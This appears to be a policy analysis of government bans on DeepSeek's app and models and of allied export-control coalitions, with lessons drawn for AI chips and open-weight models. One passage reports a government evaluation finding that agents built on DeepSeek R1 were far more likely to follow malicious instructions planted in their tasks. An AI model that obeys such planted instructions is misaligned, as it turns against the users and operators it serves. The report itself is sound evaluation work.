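In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Within days its free app had passed ChatGPT in the American App Store. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where the intelligence law that worries Huawei's critics applies. The US Navy banned its personnel from using the company's models on 24 January, and governments in Europe, Asia and Australia acted within two weeks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces these measures through the first year.

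| Place | First measure in 2025 | Legal basis | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 January | Orders by individual agencies and states | Navy, Pentagon, NASA, House of Representatives and many state governments |
| Italy | 30 January | EU data protection law | Data of everyone in Italy |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Cabinet regulation of 2019 | Public bodies, state schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure |
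| Australia | 4 February | Direction under the federal security policy | Federal government systems and devices |
| South Korea | Early February | Ministry decisions; data protection law for the app | Several ministries; new downloads of the app until 28 April |
| Canada | 7 February | Recommendation by the government's chief information officer | Mobile devices in federal departments |
| Czech Republic | 9 July | Cybersecurity law | State administration and critical infrastructure |

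Most of these measures bind only public bodies, which a government can instruct without passing a new law. In Italy, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) went further and barred DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority acted because Italians could still use the website. The breaches it cited included a privacy policy available only in English, inadequate safeguards for data stored in China and the lack of an EU representative.

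South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Beijing cloud platform without their consent, according to AFP's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* (2025). DeepSeek withdrew the app from South Korean stores at the regulator's request, stopped the transfers and made the app available again after ten weeks. The Italian order was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models, and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025, but neither company removed it.

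American rules on DeepSeek varied by agency and state. Virginia's governor banned the app from state devices and networks, including those of public universities, and Kansas restricted it by law. A bill in Congress to remove DeepSeek from all federal devices had not passed by January 2026.

### Parallel decisions with little coordination

Fortune (2025) reported bans in Taiwan, Australia and South Korea within a single week. The governments mostly used tools they already had, so the speed need not mean that they had an agreement. Taiwan's digital ministry relied on the 2019 regulation, according to Taipei Times (2025). Australia used the same kind of direction it had issued against TikTok in April 2023, according to the list in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

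The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took the clearest formal step towards joint action. According to the minutes of its *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), members agreed on 11 February to coordinate on DeepSeek through a task force they had created for ChatGPT. They also set up a quick response team, but left each regulator free to act alone.

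Governments influenced one another. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, drew on classified information from partners for its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). It also listed ten countries and territories that had already acted, and argued that such a varied group must have identified a real risk. That argument is weaker than it looks, because governments that share intelligence do not reach fully independent conclusions. Insurance Journal (2026) also notes that India, one of the ten, had told finance ministry staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek.

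### Flaws in the app and in the model

The evidence of poor security in DeepSeek's app is strong. NÚKIB reported that the iPhone version sent some data unencrypted and used an outdated encryption method, with keys written into the code. Security researchers found an unprotected DeepSeek database containing more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. NÚKIB also found evidence that user data had reached ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

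It is less certain that DeepSeek collected users' typing rhythms, a widely repeated charge. Its early privacy policy allowed the practice, and Oregon cited this when it blocked the app. DeepSeek later told South Korea's privacy regulator that it had drafted the passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. But South Korea's intelligence service had already said that the app did collect typing patterns.

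A company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers avoids the app's flaws, but not the problems in the weights. A 2025 evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones, according to the CAISI results that Christakis and Raj cite. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to outcompete Chinese ones, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Users can retrain a model to change its answers, though they may not find every problem.

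### Blocking an app and banning a model

A government can remove an app from official phones and block a website on its own networks. Restricting DeepSeek's programming interface is harder, because another company's product can send requests to China without the user noticing. A network block doesn't stop someone who has already downloaded the weights, who can retrain the model, merge it with another, rename it and run it offline. Users of an open-weight model need nothing more from its developer, unlike operators that buy from Huawei, which usually need the company for maintenance.

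Some governments therefore allowed downloaded models. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. The Australian state of Victoria made a similar exception in its *Administrative Guideline*. Both exemptions require the entire code to be open to inspection. This gives only partial assurance, because an inspector can read the program that runs a model but cannot work out from billions of weights how the model will behave in every situation.

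India's technology minister proposed hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. By contrast, in applying guidance from the US Department of Energy, the University of Idaho banned even DeepSeek's downloadable models from devices that the department owns.

### Chinese models in Western products

Many Western companies now build on Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent and that the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Moonshot's Kimi. The maker of the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations.

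In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may be more sensitive to price than most businesses. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese open models account for most AI work worldwide. This claim is hard to verify because no public count covers all the work that companies send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic or run on their own machines.

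Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 per cent, according to a Stanford analysis that Christakis and Raj cite. By September 2025, 63 per cent of the new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release, while governments were banning the app.

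DeepSeek's share of chatbot use stayed low in North America and Europe, but Microsoft estimated it at 43 per cent in Russia and between 11 and 18 per cent in parts of Africa. Christakis and Raj partly credit Western regulators for the low share. But Western users also had ChatGPT and other established rivals, which American companies do not offer in Russia, so the low share is weak evidence that the bans worked.

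### Proposals for wider bans

The Australian and Czech measures name DeepSeek and its affiliates, so they do not cover Qwen or Kimi. In the United States, the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived discussion of broader measures against Chinese models. Officials considered procurement limits, security warnings and the Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. The Entity List is poorly suited to restricting these models because it limits what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its models.

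By November officials were discussing a milder proposal that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Disclosure might discourage companies from using the models without imposing restrictions that could anger American industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support within the administration.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two stricter proposals in Congress. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese companies. The restriction would also cover "derivative models", which developers make by substantially reusing a restricted model's weights or outputs.

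An American software company that had built on Kimi might then have to rebuild its product or give up federal customers. Enforcement would depend heavily on honest declarations, because a developer can retrain a model and merge it with others until its origin is hard to prove. Section 1651 would also cover American models trained on a Chinese model's answers, even if the developer never downloaded any Chinese weights.

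### The control on unpublished weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports and introduced the first American export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. About 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their full speed would take 100 days to reach that threshold. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries were largely exempt.

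The control did not apply to open-weight models, or to private models less capable than the best open one. Each open-weight model that surpassed the previous best, including any from China, would therefore have reduced the number of private models the control covered. The licence requirement could also do little to prevent theft, and it did not cover Chinese customers who used a model online without receiving its weights.

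The Trump administration dropped this control in May 2025 along with the rest of the rule. No ally is known to have adopted a matching control on weights. Few allies had companies that trained models on this scale, so most had little to control. Washington could still restrict individual companies, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

American companies also set their own limits. In 2024 OpenAI blocked access from China to its API. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate.

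### Measures against distillation

A developer that cannot obtain an American model's weights can still use distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model on them. AI companies everywhere use this method, often on their own models. American companies object when competitors use false accounts or break the terms of service to distill their models.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They call this practice the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions.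 The agencies also count an open-weight OpenAI model among those that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone adapt that model.

Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good answers. He thinks ending illicit distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the American charges groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them.

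By late November 2026 the US government had threatened sanctions but had not punished any Chinese AI company for distillation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to put the companies involved on the Entity List. She argues that a longer American lead would give developers more time to make their models safe. Fedasiuk would punish fraud but leave distillation legal. He thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and warns that it would protect two or three large companies and harm everyone else.

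Anthropic has meanwhile strengthened its own defences. According to Zhou, it reported in October that new safeguards had reduced extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99 per cent and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged that it had lost revenue and might disrupt legitimate users. It also urged other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers would otherwise move to a less protected service. If one American AI company refuses business, another can take it, just as Tokyo Electron could take business that Lam Research refused.

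The three security agencies called for a coordinated response including allied nations, and the State Department has raised the issue with foreign governments. But no allied agency issued the warning with the three agencies, and no ally is known to have adopted specific rules against distillation.

### The case against banning models

Chinese open models are cheaper than the leading American services and good enough for many tasks, so a ban would raise costs for the companies that use them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Nvidia benefits when developers run any model on its chips, but software engineers with no such interest also oppose a ban. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers and keeps its data separate. If so, Airbnb's use of these models sends no data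 to China for a ban to stop. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, replies that other risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Supporters of restrictions also fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers for new versions.

A broad ban would also affect research. Outside researchers can examine and alter an open-weight model in ways that a hosted service does not permit, and they need access to Chinese models to look for security flaws or censorship. NÚKIB exempted security testing and research from its warning, and the FIREWALL Act has a narrower exception for security research. Neither exception would cover a university group that wanted to run an inexpensive model on government-owned equipment for work in another field.

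Users in poorer countries have fewer alternatives. Bright Simons of the Ghanaian think tank Imani says Africans cannot afford expensive AI services and must choose between Meta's open Llama models and Chinese ones. Christakis and Raj say European regulators may have made Europe more dependent on American AI by constraining DeepSeek.

More competition from American open models would make Chinese models easier to exclude, just as Ericsson and Nokia made it possible to replace Huawei. Meta and Nvidia publish such models, and the start-up Reflection AI released its first, Beam, in October 2026. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI. If American open models match Qwen and Kimi on price and quality, companies may switch to them without a ban.

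## Why some coalitions held and others failed

The United States led or encouraged every coalition in the table. The coalitions differed in how members made decisions, who paid, and what happened to members that departed from the group's policy.

| Coalition | Legal form and decision rule | Share of supply held | Who bore the cost | Compensation | Enforcement | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
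| CoCom | Informal; every member had a veto | Most advanced Western technology, but not the neutrals' | Exporters, Americans most | American aid at first | National customs and courts; US re-export rules | 1950–1994 |
| Pipeline sanctions | US orders to firms in Europe; no allied decision | Partial; Europeans had other sources | American and European equipment makers | None | US export bans on defiant firms | December 1981 to November 1982 |
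| Wassenaar | Informal; consensus on lists, national licensing | Broad, but without China and Taiwan | Exporters | None | National | Since 1996 |
| Huawei exclusions | National laws and a voluntary EU toolbox | None, as members are buyers; Huawei and ZTE kept about 30% of the EU mobile market | Network operators | US subsidies for rural operators | Telecoms regulators | Since 2018 |
| Russia controls | Parallel national laws | At most 75% of shipments of listed goods before the war, at most 25% since | Exporters | Exemption from US rules | Entity List, threats to banks | Since 2022 |
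| Chipmaking equipment | Unpublished deal; national licensing | About 90% | Toolmakers, Americans first | Exemption from US rules | National licences; US claims over foreign machines | Since 2023 |
| AI chips | US rules and bilateral deals | Nearly all advanced chips | Nvidia and foreign buyers | Chip licences for Gulf states | Entity List, US prosecutions, some local help | Since 2022, on changing terms |
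| DeepSeek bans | Separate national orders | None; anyone can download the models | Public bodies, slightly | None | Blocks on official devices | Since 2025 |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration | Large, but members withhold nothing | Nobody so far | $250 million planned | None | Since 2025 |

The last column is a poor measure of success. Wassenaar has lasted thirty years partly because it requires little of its members, and Russia could obstruct it from inside without any member leaving.

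### Three theories of cooperation

Joint restrictions usually begin with one government that wants them more than the others do. The political scientist Lisa Martin argues in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that this leader often has to coerce its partners as well as the target. The partners may favour the restriction, but each would prefer the others to bear the cost. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin, 1993) describes how a leader links the restriction to something else its partners care about, through a threat or a side payment. The partners have to believe that the leader will follow through, and they are more likely to believe it if the leader has adopted a measure that hurts its own economy or has committed itself through an international organisation, because backing out would then damage its reputation.

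In Martin's data on 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, costly measures were associated with wide cooperation. But her estimates of how many states will join are very imprecise, because each state that joins makes others more likely to follow. In all her examples, the margin of error includes the possibility that no other state joins the leader.

The pipeline dispute of 1982 fits her argument. American firms lobbied Congress to relax the sanctions, and members introduced bills to end them. European governments could reasonably doubt that Congress would support a trade war over the pipeline. In October 2022, by contrast, the United States restricted its own toolmakers before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to any restrictions, and both did so within four months.

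Michael Mastanduno puts more weight on how the leader behaves. In *Economic Containment* (1992), his history of CoCom, he argues that the United States held the practical veto, although every member formally had one. A later article, *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), finds that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. Discipline weakened in the 1970s as the United States asked for more exceptions and the other members followed. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

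A leader can also lose its partners by asking for too much. Lind and Mastanduno think restrictions tend to spread because civilian and military industry overlap, because officials use controls to respond to each new foreign crisis, and because politicians criticize any gap in the controls. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its CoCom partners to restrict even common personal computers. A former Biden administration official told them that keeping the controls on China narrow was a daily fight.

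Several statistical studies have found that sanctions with more participants were no more successful than others, or even less so. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) tested possible reasons using data on sanctions from 1914 to 1990. It found that sanctions failed because members of improvised coalitions changed their minds, and targets had learned to wait for that, rather than because governments bargained too rigidly with the target or among themselves.

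The coalition behind the grain embargo against the Soviet Union did not hold. In January 1980, days after President Carter announced the embargo, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina dropped out, Australia and Canada began to sell more, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

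Drezner argues that an international organisation can prevent this kind of collapse, mostly by reassuring members that the others are still cooperating. It can also channel side payments to wavering governments and help them resist lobbying at home. Punishing defectors is less useful, since the remaining members often lose interest in punishment once a member has defected.

Drezner's statistics are stronger evidence that improvised coalitions do badly than that organisations help. In his model of how much the target concedes, a broad coalition without an organisation scores about 1.8 points lower than a state acting alone, on the model's scale, while a broad coalition with an organisation scores only about 0.5 points higher.

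His results also apply less directly to technology controls, which mostly aim to deny the target something rather than win a concession, so the target's losses matter more. These averaged about 1 per cent of national income when the leader had no partners, 3.3 per cent under broad improvised coalitions and 3.7 per cent under broad coalitions with an organisation. An improvised coalition can therefore do nearly as much damage as an organised one while its members keep refusing to sell.

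Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (2014) argues that small organisations such as the EU should secure their members' cooperation on sanctions far better than large ones such as the United Nations. The Russia coalition has lasted without a body like CoCom, perhaps partly because 27 of its 38 governments belong to the EU.

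### A supplier's choice

A simple model shows why such coalitions need payments, threats or reassurance. Suppose a supplier state earns *g* a year by selling to the target. A joint refusal would be worth *v* a year to its security, but the refusal fails if anyone sells. Even if the state is sure that all the others will refuse, it refuses unaided only if *v* is at least as large as *g*. Otherwise it needs a payment for refusing, or a penalty for selling, of at least *g − v*. For example, if *g* is 8 and *v* is 5, the payment or penalty must be at least 3.

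A state that is less confident that the others will refuse needs a larger payment. If it sees a probability *p* that they all will, its own refusal is worth only *pv* on average, so it needs a payment of *g − pv*. At even odds, this is 5.5. A state that is certain someone else will sell needs the full 8, because its refusal would achieve nothing.

In a larger group, it is harder for each state to stay confident that the others will hold firm. If each of the other suppliers has an independent 95 per cent chance of holding firm, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent with two others but only 60 per cent with ten, so the payment each state needs rises from about 3.5 to 5. This is one way a larger coalition can do worse, and it is why reassurance can partly replace money.

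The target can also raise *g*. A premium like the one Argentina received would raise *g* from 8 to 10 and the payment needed from 3 to 5. Retaliation has the same effect, since a government that expects to lose another 2 if it joins must be paid 2 more to do so.

As the target builds substitutes, it buys less, so the supplier earns less from selling to it. Refusing to sell also becomes less valuable because it denies the target less. Whether the coalition holds depends on whether the supplier's earnings from the target or the value of refusing falls faster.

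| Situation | *g* | *v* | Payment or penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Both fall by half | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The target can manage without imports but still prefers them | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| The target's government orders its companies to buy at home | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, the leader has to offer members more to refuse sales, and the refusal achieves less. China's use of older lithography machines to make advanced chips moved the coalition toward this row, because Chinese factories still wanted better machines but could do a good deal without them. In the fourth row, the coalition holds without sacrifice because its members have little left to deny. Beijing's order that chipmakers buy half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers moves the coalition toward the fourth row, at least for etching and deposition.

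The model overstates the effect of a single small seller, which seldom ruins a restriction completely, although the substitution formula in the first section shows that even a small share can undo much of it. The model also treats *g* as a fixed loss, but a supplier with a full order book can sell the same machines to someone else. ASML probably loses less by refusing sales now than it would have in 2023, because demand for AI chips is strong.

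Lind and Mastanduno compare CoCom with today's chip controls. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded a tenth of the CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of SK Hynix has said the company could not recover from losing the Chinese market. The allies therefore have more to lose by restricting exports than CoCom's members did, and most of them see China as less dangerous than those members considered the Soviet bloc.

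### Six explanations against the record

#### Share of supply

The restriction on EUV machines best supports this explanation, because the Netherlands controls the whole supply and needed no partner. Lind and Mastanduno consider concentrated supply the only condition that is as favourable today as it was for CoCom.

Coalition countries dominated the Russian market for machine tools before they restricted exports, but Chinese suppliers then took it over. When an outsider can expand production, a coalition's earlier market share is a poor guide to whether its restrictions will work. A better test is whether anyone else can make the item at an acceptable quality, and how soon.

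#### A shared view of the threat

European governments saw Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a danger to themselves, adopted controls within weeks and kept adding sanctions after China retaliated. The Korean War had a similar effect on CoCom. According to *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988), it made Western Europeans more willing to accept the broad economic warfare that the United States wanted.

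The Netherlands is a clear exception because it restricted ASML's sales in 2023 despite facing no direct threat from China. Living close to a threat can also make a government more cautious, because it may agree with Washington about the danger but conclude that joining a coalition would increase it. Norway, Denmark and Belgium worried more than most about economic warfare in the early Cold War because they were exposed to a Soviet attack. South Korea and Taiwan now fear both provoking China and being drawn into an American war with it.

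#### Compensation

The Emirati company G42 is unlikely to have agreed to remove its Huawei equipment without the prospect of American investment and chips. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that Washington must now offset the uneven costs its AI controls impose on allied economies.

CoCom is the main evidence that compensation is not essential, because it outlived large-scale American aid by decades. Japan and the Netherlands also joined the equipment controls without any known payment, although the terms of their deal are secret.

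Some compensation weakens the restriction. The Biden administration let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC keep equipping their factories in China, which Lind and Mastanduno describe as putting the coalition's solidarity before the embargo's effectiveness. Cash payments would not weaken the embargo in this way, but no government has offered them to allied toolmakers.

#### Binding domestic law

The Clean Network shows what happens without it. Most of its EU members endorsed the programme without using legal powers against high-risk suppliers.

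A strong law excludes vendors only if the government is willing to use it. High-risk suppliers kept a larger share of the radio network in Italy, despite its strong legal powers, than in Spain, which was wary of a ban. CoCom lasted for decades without a treaty because its members put the common list into their own law, which suggests that national rules matter more than the legal status of the agreement between governments.

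#### Enforcement against third parties

Threats to foreign banks had different results in India and China. India's surge in sales of electronic components to Russia ended soon after a reported American warning, but China's sales continued. The United States would have risked less by cutting off an Indian bank than a large Chinese one, and China had its own reasons to keep Russia supplied.

Coalitions also struggle to check their own members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that inspections were vital to the ones on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system and failed to detect a secret Soviet programme. CoCom had no inspectors either, and it missed Kongsberg's illegal sales for years. Machine tools would have been harder to inspect than warheads, though, because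 thousands of companies sell them legally.

#### Whether the leader keeps its own rules

France defended its sales of milling machines to the Soviet Union partly by saying that détente was in fashion and that CoCom did not work very well. These excuses were easy to make while the United States was requesting its own exceptions. The United States also pressed Europeans to give up their pipeline contracts in 1982, a year after it had resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union. Tan makes a similar complaint about American sales of H200 chips to China.

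The consequences have been smaller than this explanation predicts. CoCom survived the American exceptions of the 1970s by almost twenty years. Japan and the Netherlands have so far kept their equipment controls despite the H200 sales. Mansfield (1995) points out in *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* that a dissatisfied CoCom member could relax its enforcement without leaving. The damage may therefore be slow licensing checks and refusals to adopt new controls, which outsiders find hard to measure.

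#### How the explanations fit together

Control of supply and perceived threat seem to matter most, because the other four factors cannot replace them. Washington can pay or threaten a reluctant supplier, but this does not help if China can make the item itself. If a government sees little danger, the payments have to continue for as long as the restriction lasts. Compensation, law and enforcement made the greatest difference where a government was undecided, as South Korea was about restrictions on Russia in 2022.

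### Agreed and imposed controls

The United States can negotiate a restriction with its allies or use its extraterritorial rules to impose one on their companies. Tan describes imposing restrictions as faster and more comprehensive but more likely to alienate partners. Speed matters because a delay gives the target time to stockpile, as Chinese chipmakers did before the Dutch rule of 2023.

An export control can be imposed without an allied government's agreement, but it still needs that government's tolerance. The United States twice claimed authority over foreign companies that relied on American technology. The 1982 sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline, the standard warning against imposing controls, collapsed within a year. France had ordered a company on its soil to defy them. The 2020 rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, and TSMC obeyed it. Taiwan's government did not order TSMC to defy the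 rule, and the company had no substitute for American tools.

Allies later agreed to some controls that had first been imposed on them. For example, the Dutch government replaced American licensing of two older ASML models with its own because it preferred to make the decisions itself, even if they were much the same. The exemptions for allies with matching rules are supposed to work the same way.

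Coercion can also make an ally less willing to refuse. Suppose the government in the model would lose votes by giving in to a foreign threat, which lowers *v* from 5 to 4. The penalty then has to be 4 instead of 3. The Dutch government's objection to American control over ASML's sales under the MATCH Act suggests that this effect is real.

CoCom's 1954 list revision is the best example of a bargain. Britain wanted much shorter lists, and American officials worried about having to apply controls against Western Europe itself if the allies broke away. The members cut their three lists from 474 items to 252, and in a tacit exchange the allies improved their enforcement. The United States then brought its own list roughly into line. It gave up the broad economic warfare it had wanted and got an embargo that its allies were willing to enforce. The outcome supports the State Department's judgment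 in 1950, when it resisted other departments' proposals to coerce the allies.

Negotiating an agreement of this kind takes patience, and it may come too late for a technology that changes every two years. Imposing a control first and negotiating afterwards can suit a narrow item with few makers, as it did with ASML's older machines. It works much less well for a broad restriction, because the allied government has to police thousands of its own companies and can quietly enforce the restriction poorly.

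### Few cases and mostly one leader

Nine coalitions are too few to separate six explanations statistically, especially since the explanations overlap. Governments that share a view of the threat also tend to pass strict laws and enforce them. The cases are not independent either, because many of the same governments appear in most rows of the table, and Washington designed its 2022 controls on Russia after trying similar rules on Huawei. Seven of the nine coalitions were still running in December 2026, so nobody knows how long they will last.

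The United States was the main organiser in nearly all of these cases, and it led more than half of the sanctions in Drezner's much larger data set. A leader with a smaller market, or without the dollar and a dominant position in chip technology, might need different methods, but the record contains almost no evidence about that.

The most serious gap in the record is the absence of coalitions that never formed. Martin notes that if several governments each wait for another to lead, no sanctions follow and the episode never enters the data. Every recorded coalition then appears to have had a leader, even if many potential leaders tried and gave up. Governments also have little reason to publicise a proposal that their partners rejected in private. Cooperation therefore probably looks easier in the record than it is, and the methods that failed earliest are the least likely to appear there.

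## Which lessons carry over to AI chips and AI models

An AI service depends on chipmaking machines, chips, data centres that rent out computing power, and models that companies either host or publish. A coalition's chances of success differ greatly between these layers. The last column of the table shows what buyers outside China would pay to do without a Chinese vendor.

| Layer | Governments that must agree | Counting and tracing | How fast it dates | Cost of replacing a Chinese vendor |
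|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Three for most machines, one for EUV | Easy; they are few, large and need servicing | Slowly; older machines still make advanced chips | Low; few foreign factories use them |
| AI chips | The United States, Taiwan and South Korea, plus transit countries | Possible, but resellers obscure the trail | One or two years per generation | High once a data centre has installed them |
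| Remote access | Every country with large data centres | Providers keep records, but customers can use front companies | As fast as the chips | Moderate; customers can move their work |
| Hosted models | Mainly the United States, for the leading American models | Providers can count requests but cannot recall answers | Months | Low |
| Open-weight models | Every country where someone could host a copy | Practically impossible | Months, but old copies keep working | Low, unless a product depends on a retrained version |

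Chipmaking machines are best suited to control by a coalition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chip supply chain with nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, covers dual-use goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

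Advanced AI chips are harder to track, although Belfield estimates that they make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. A registry could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would record the first sale well, but diversion usually happens later, among resellers.

Chips become outdated quickly, so a buyer gains little by stockpiling them. Chipmaking machines stay useful longer, as China's use of older immersion machines shows. But rapid change in chips also makes a negotiated control list harder to maintain. Wassenaar can take three years to add an item, and by then one or two new generations of chips will be on sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a standing expert panel to revise limits on AI training. A chip coalition could use a similar panel to change its thresholds without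 a new agreement.

Restrictions on rented computing need many more governments to take part, because a customer refused in one country can try another. A customer can also divide a large job into smaller ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites the language model BLOOM, whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, its developers could have disguised the training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers would notice only if they shared their records.

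The US government can restrict access to the leading American hosted models almost alone, but no coalition can recall an open-weight model after its release. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends governing through several layers. These layers only partly make up for one another's gaps. For example, chip controls may delay the next Chinese open model, but they don't affect copies of released models that are already in use.

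### Where the 5G experience fits

Replacing Chinese AI chips in a data centre would pose similar problems to replacing Huawei radios in a mobile network. The operator would have adapted its software to the chips, would depend on the vendor for updates and spare parts, and would lose money by scrapping them early. Excluding Chinese AI chips would cost most countries little today, because Huawei cannot make enough even for China. If governments waited until Huawei had chips to spare for export, they could face removal costs like Europe's with 5G.

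The 5G campaign also shows that efforts to exclude a vendor depend heavily on the alternative offered to buyers. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* cites industry sources who rank Huawei as the largest telecoms equipment vendor even outside China, despite years of American warnings. It also finds that American export financing made no significant difference to sales in third countries. The United States starts from a stronger position in AI chips because Nvidia leads the market. But Washington now requires licences for many chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and a buyer who cannot get a licence has a reason to try Huawei. American export controls can therefore undermine efforts to keep Chinese vendors out of the same country.

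The lessons of 5G apply poorly to downloadable models, because users do not depend on the developer after the download and can disguise a model's origin far more easily than an antenna's. Chinese models that run on the developer's servers are a closer match, because the developer continues to receive users' data. But these hosted models are much easier to replace than radios, so a government has less reason to give users years to switch.

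### Designs for new coalitions

Several authors have proposed new coalitions to govern chips or AI development. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* calls for a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking equipment. Belfield describes an agreement on chip exports, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a joint project to build advanced AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a regime that could halt the largest training runs.

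| Design | Members | Decision rule | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom 2.0 | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Left open | Matching controls on equipment, later on the rest of the chip supply chain | National licensing; American rules for exports from holdouts |
| Secure Chips Agreement | At least the main chip-producing states | An international AI agency sets standards and monitors compliance | Track chips; sell large quantities only to compliant states | Loss of access to chips until a state complies |
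| Allied AI partnership | United States, democratic allies and companies | Washington decides after consulting the others | Share money, chips, staff and energy | Control over access; members can withdraw |
| Compute pause regime | Chip-producing states, then as many others as possible | Left open; a body under the G7, OECD or UN | Common thresholds, production quotas and checks on buyers | National licences, inspections, denial of tools and software |

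#### A successor to CoCom

The equipment proposal is the closest to what governments already do. The STRIDE Act, a bill that a House committee approved in April 2026, would direct the State Department to agree on common objectives with allies. It would also extend coordination to chemicals such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on wafers. The Just Security proposal would reward cooperation with trade terms. In a recent trade agreement, Taiwan agreed to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. The MATCH Act would add a threat against countries that do not cooperate.

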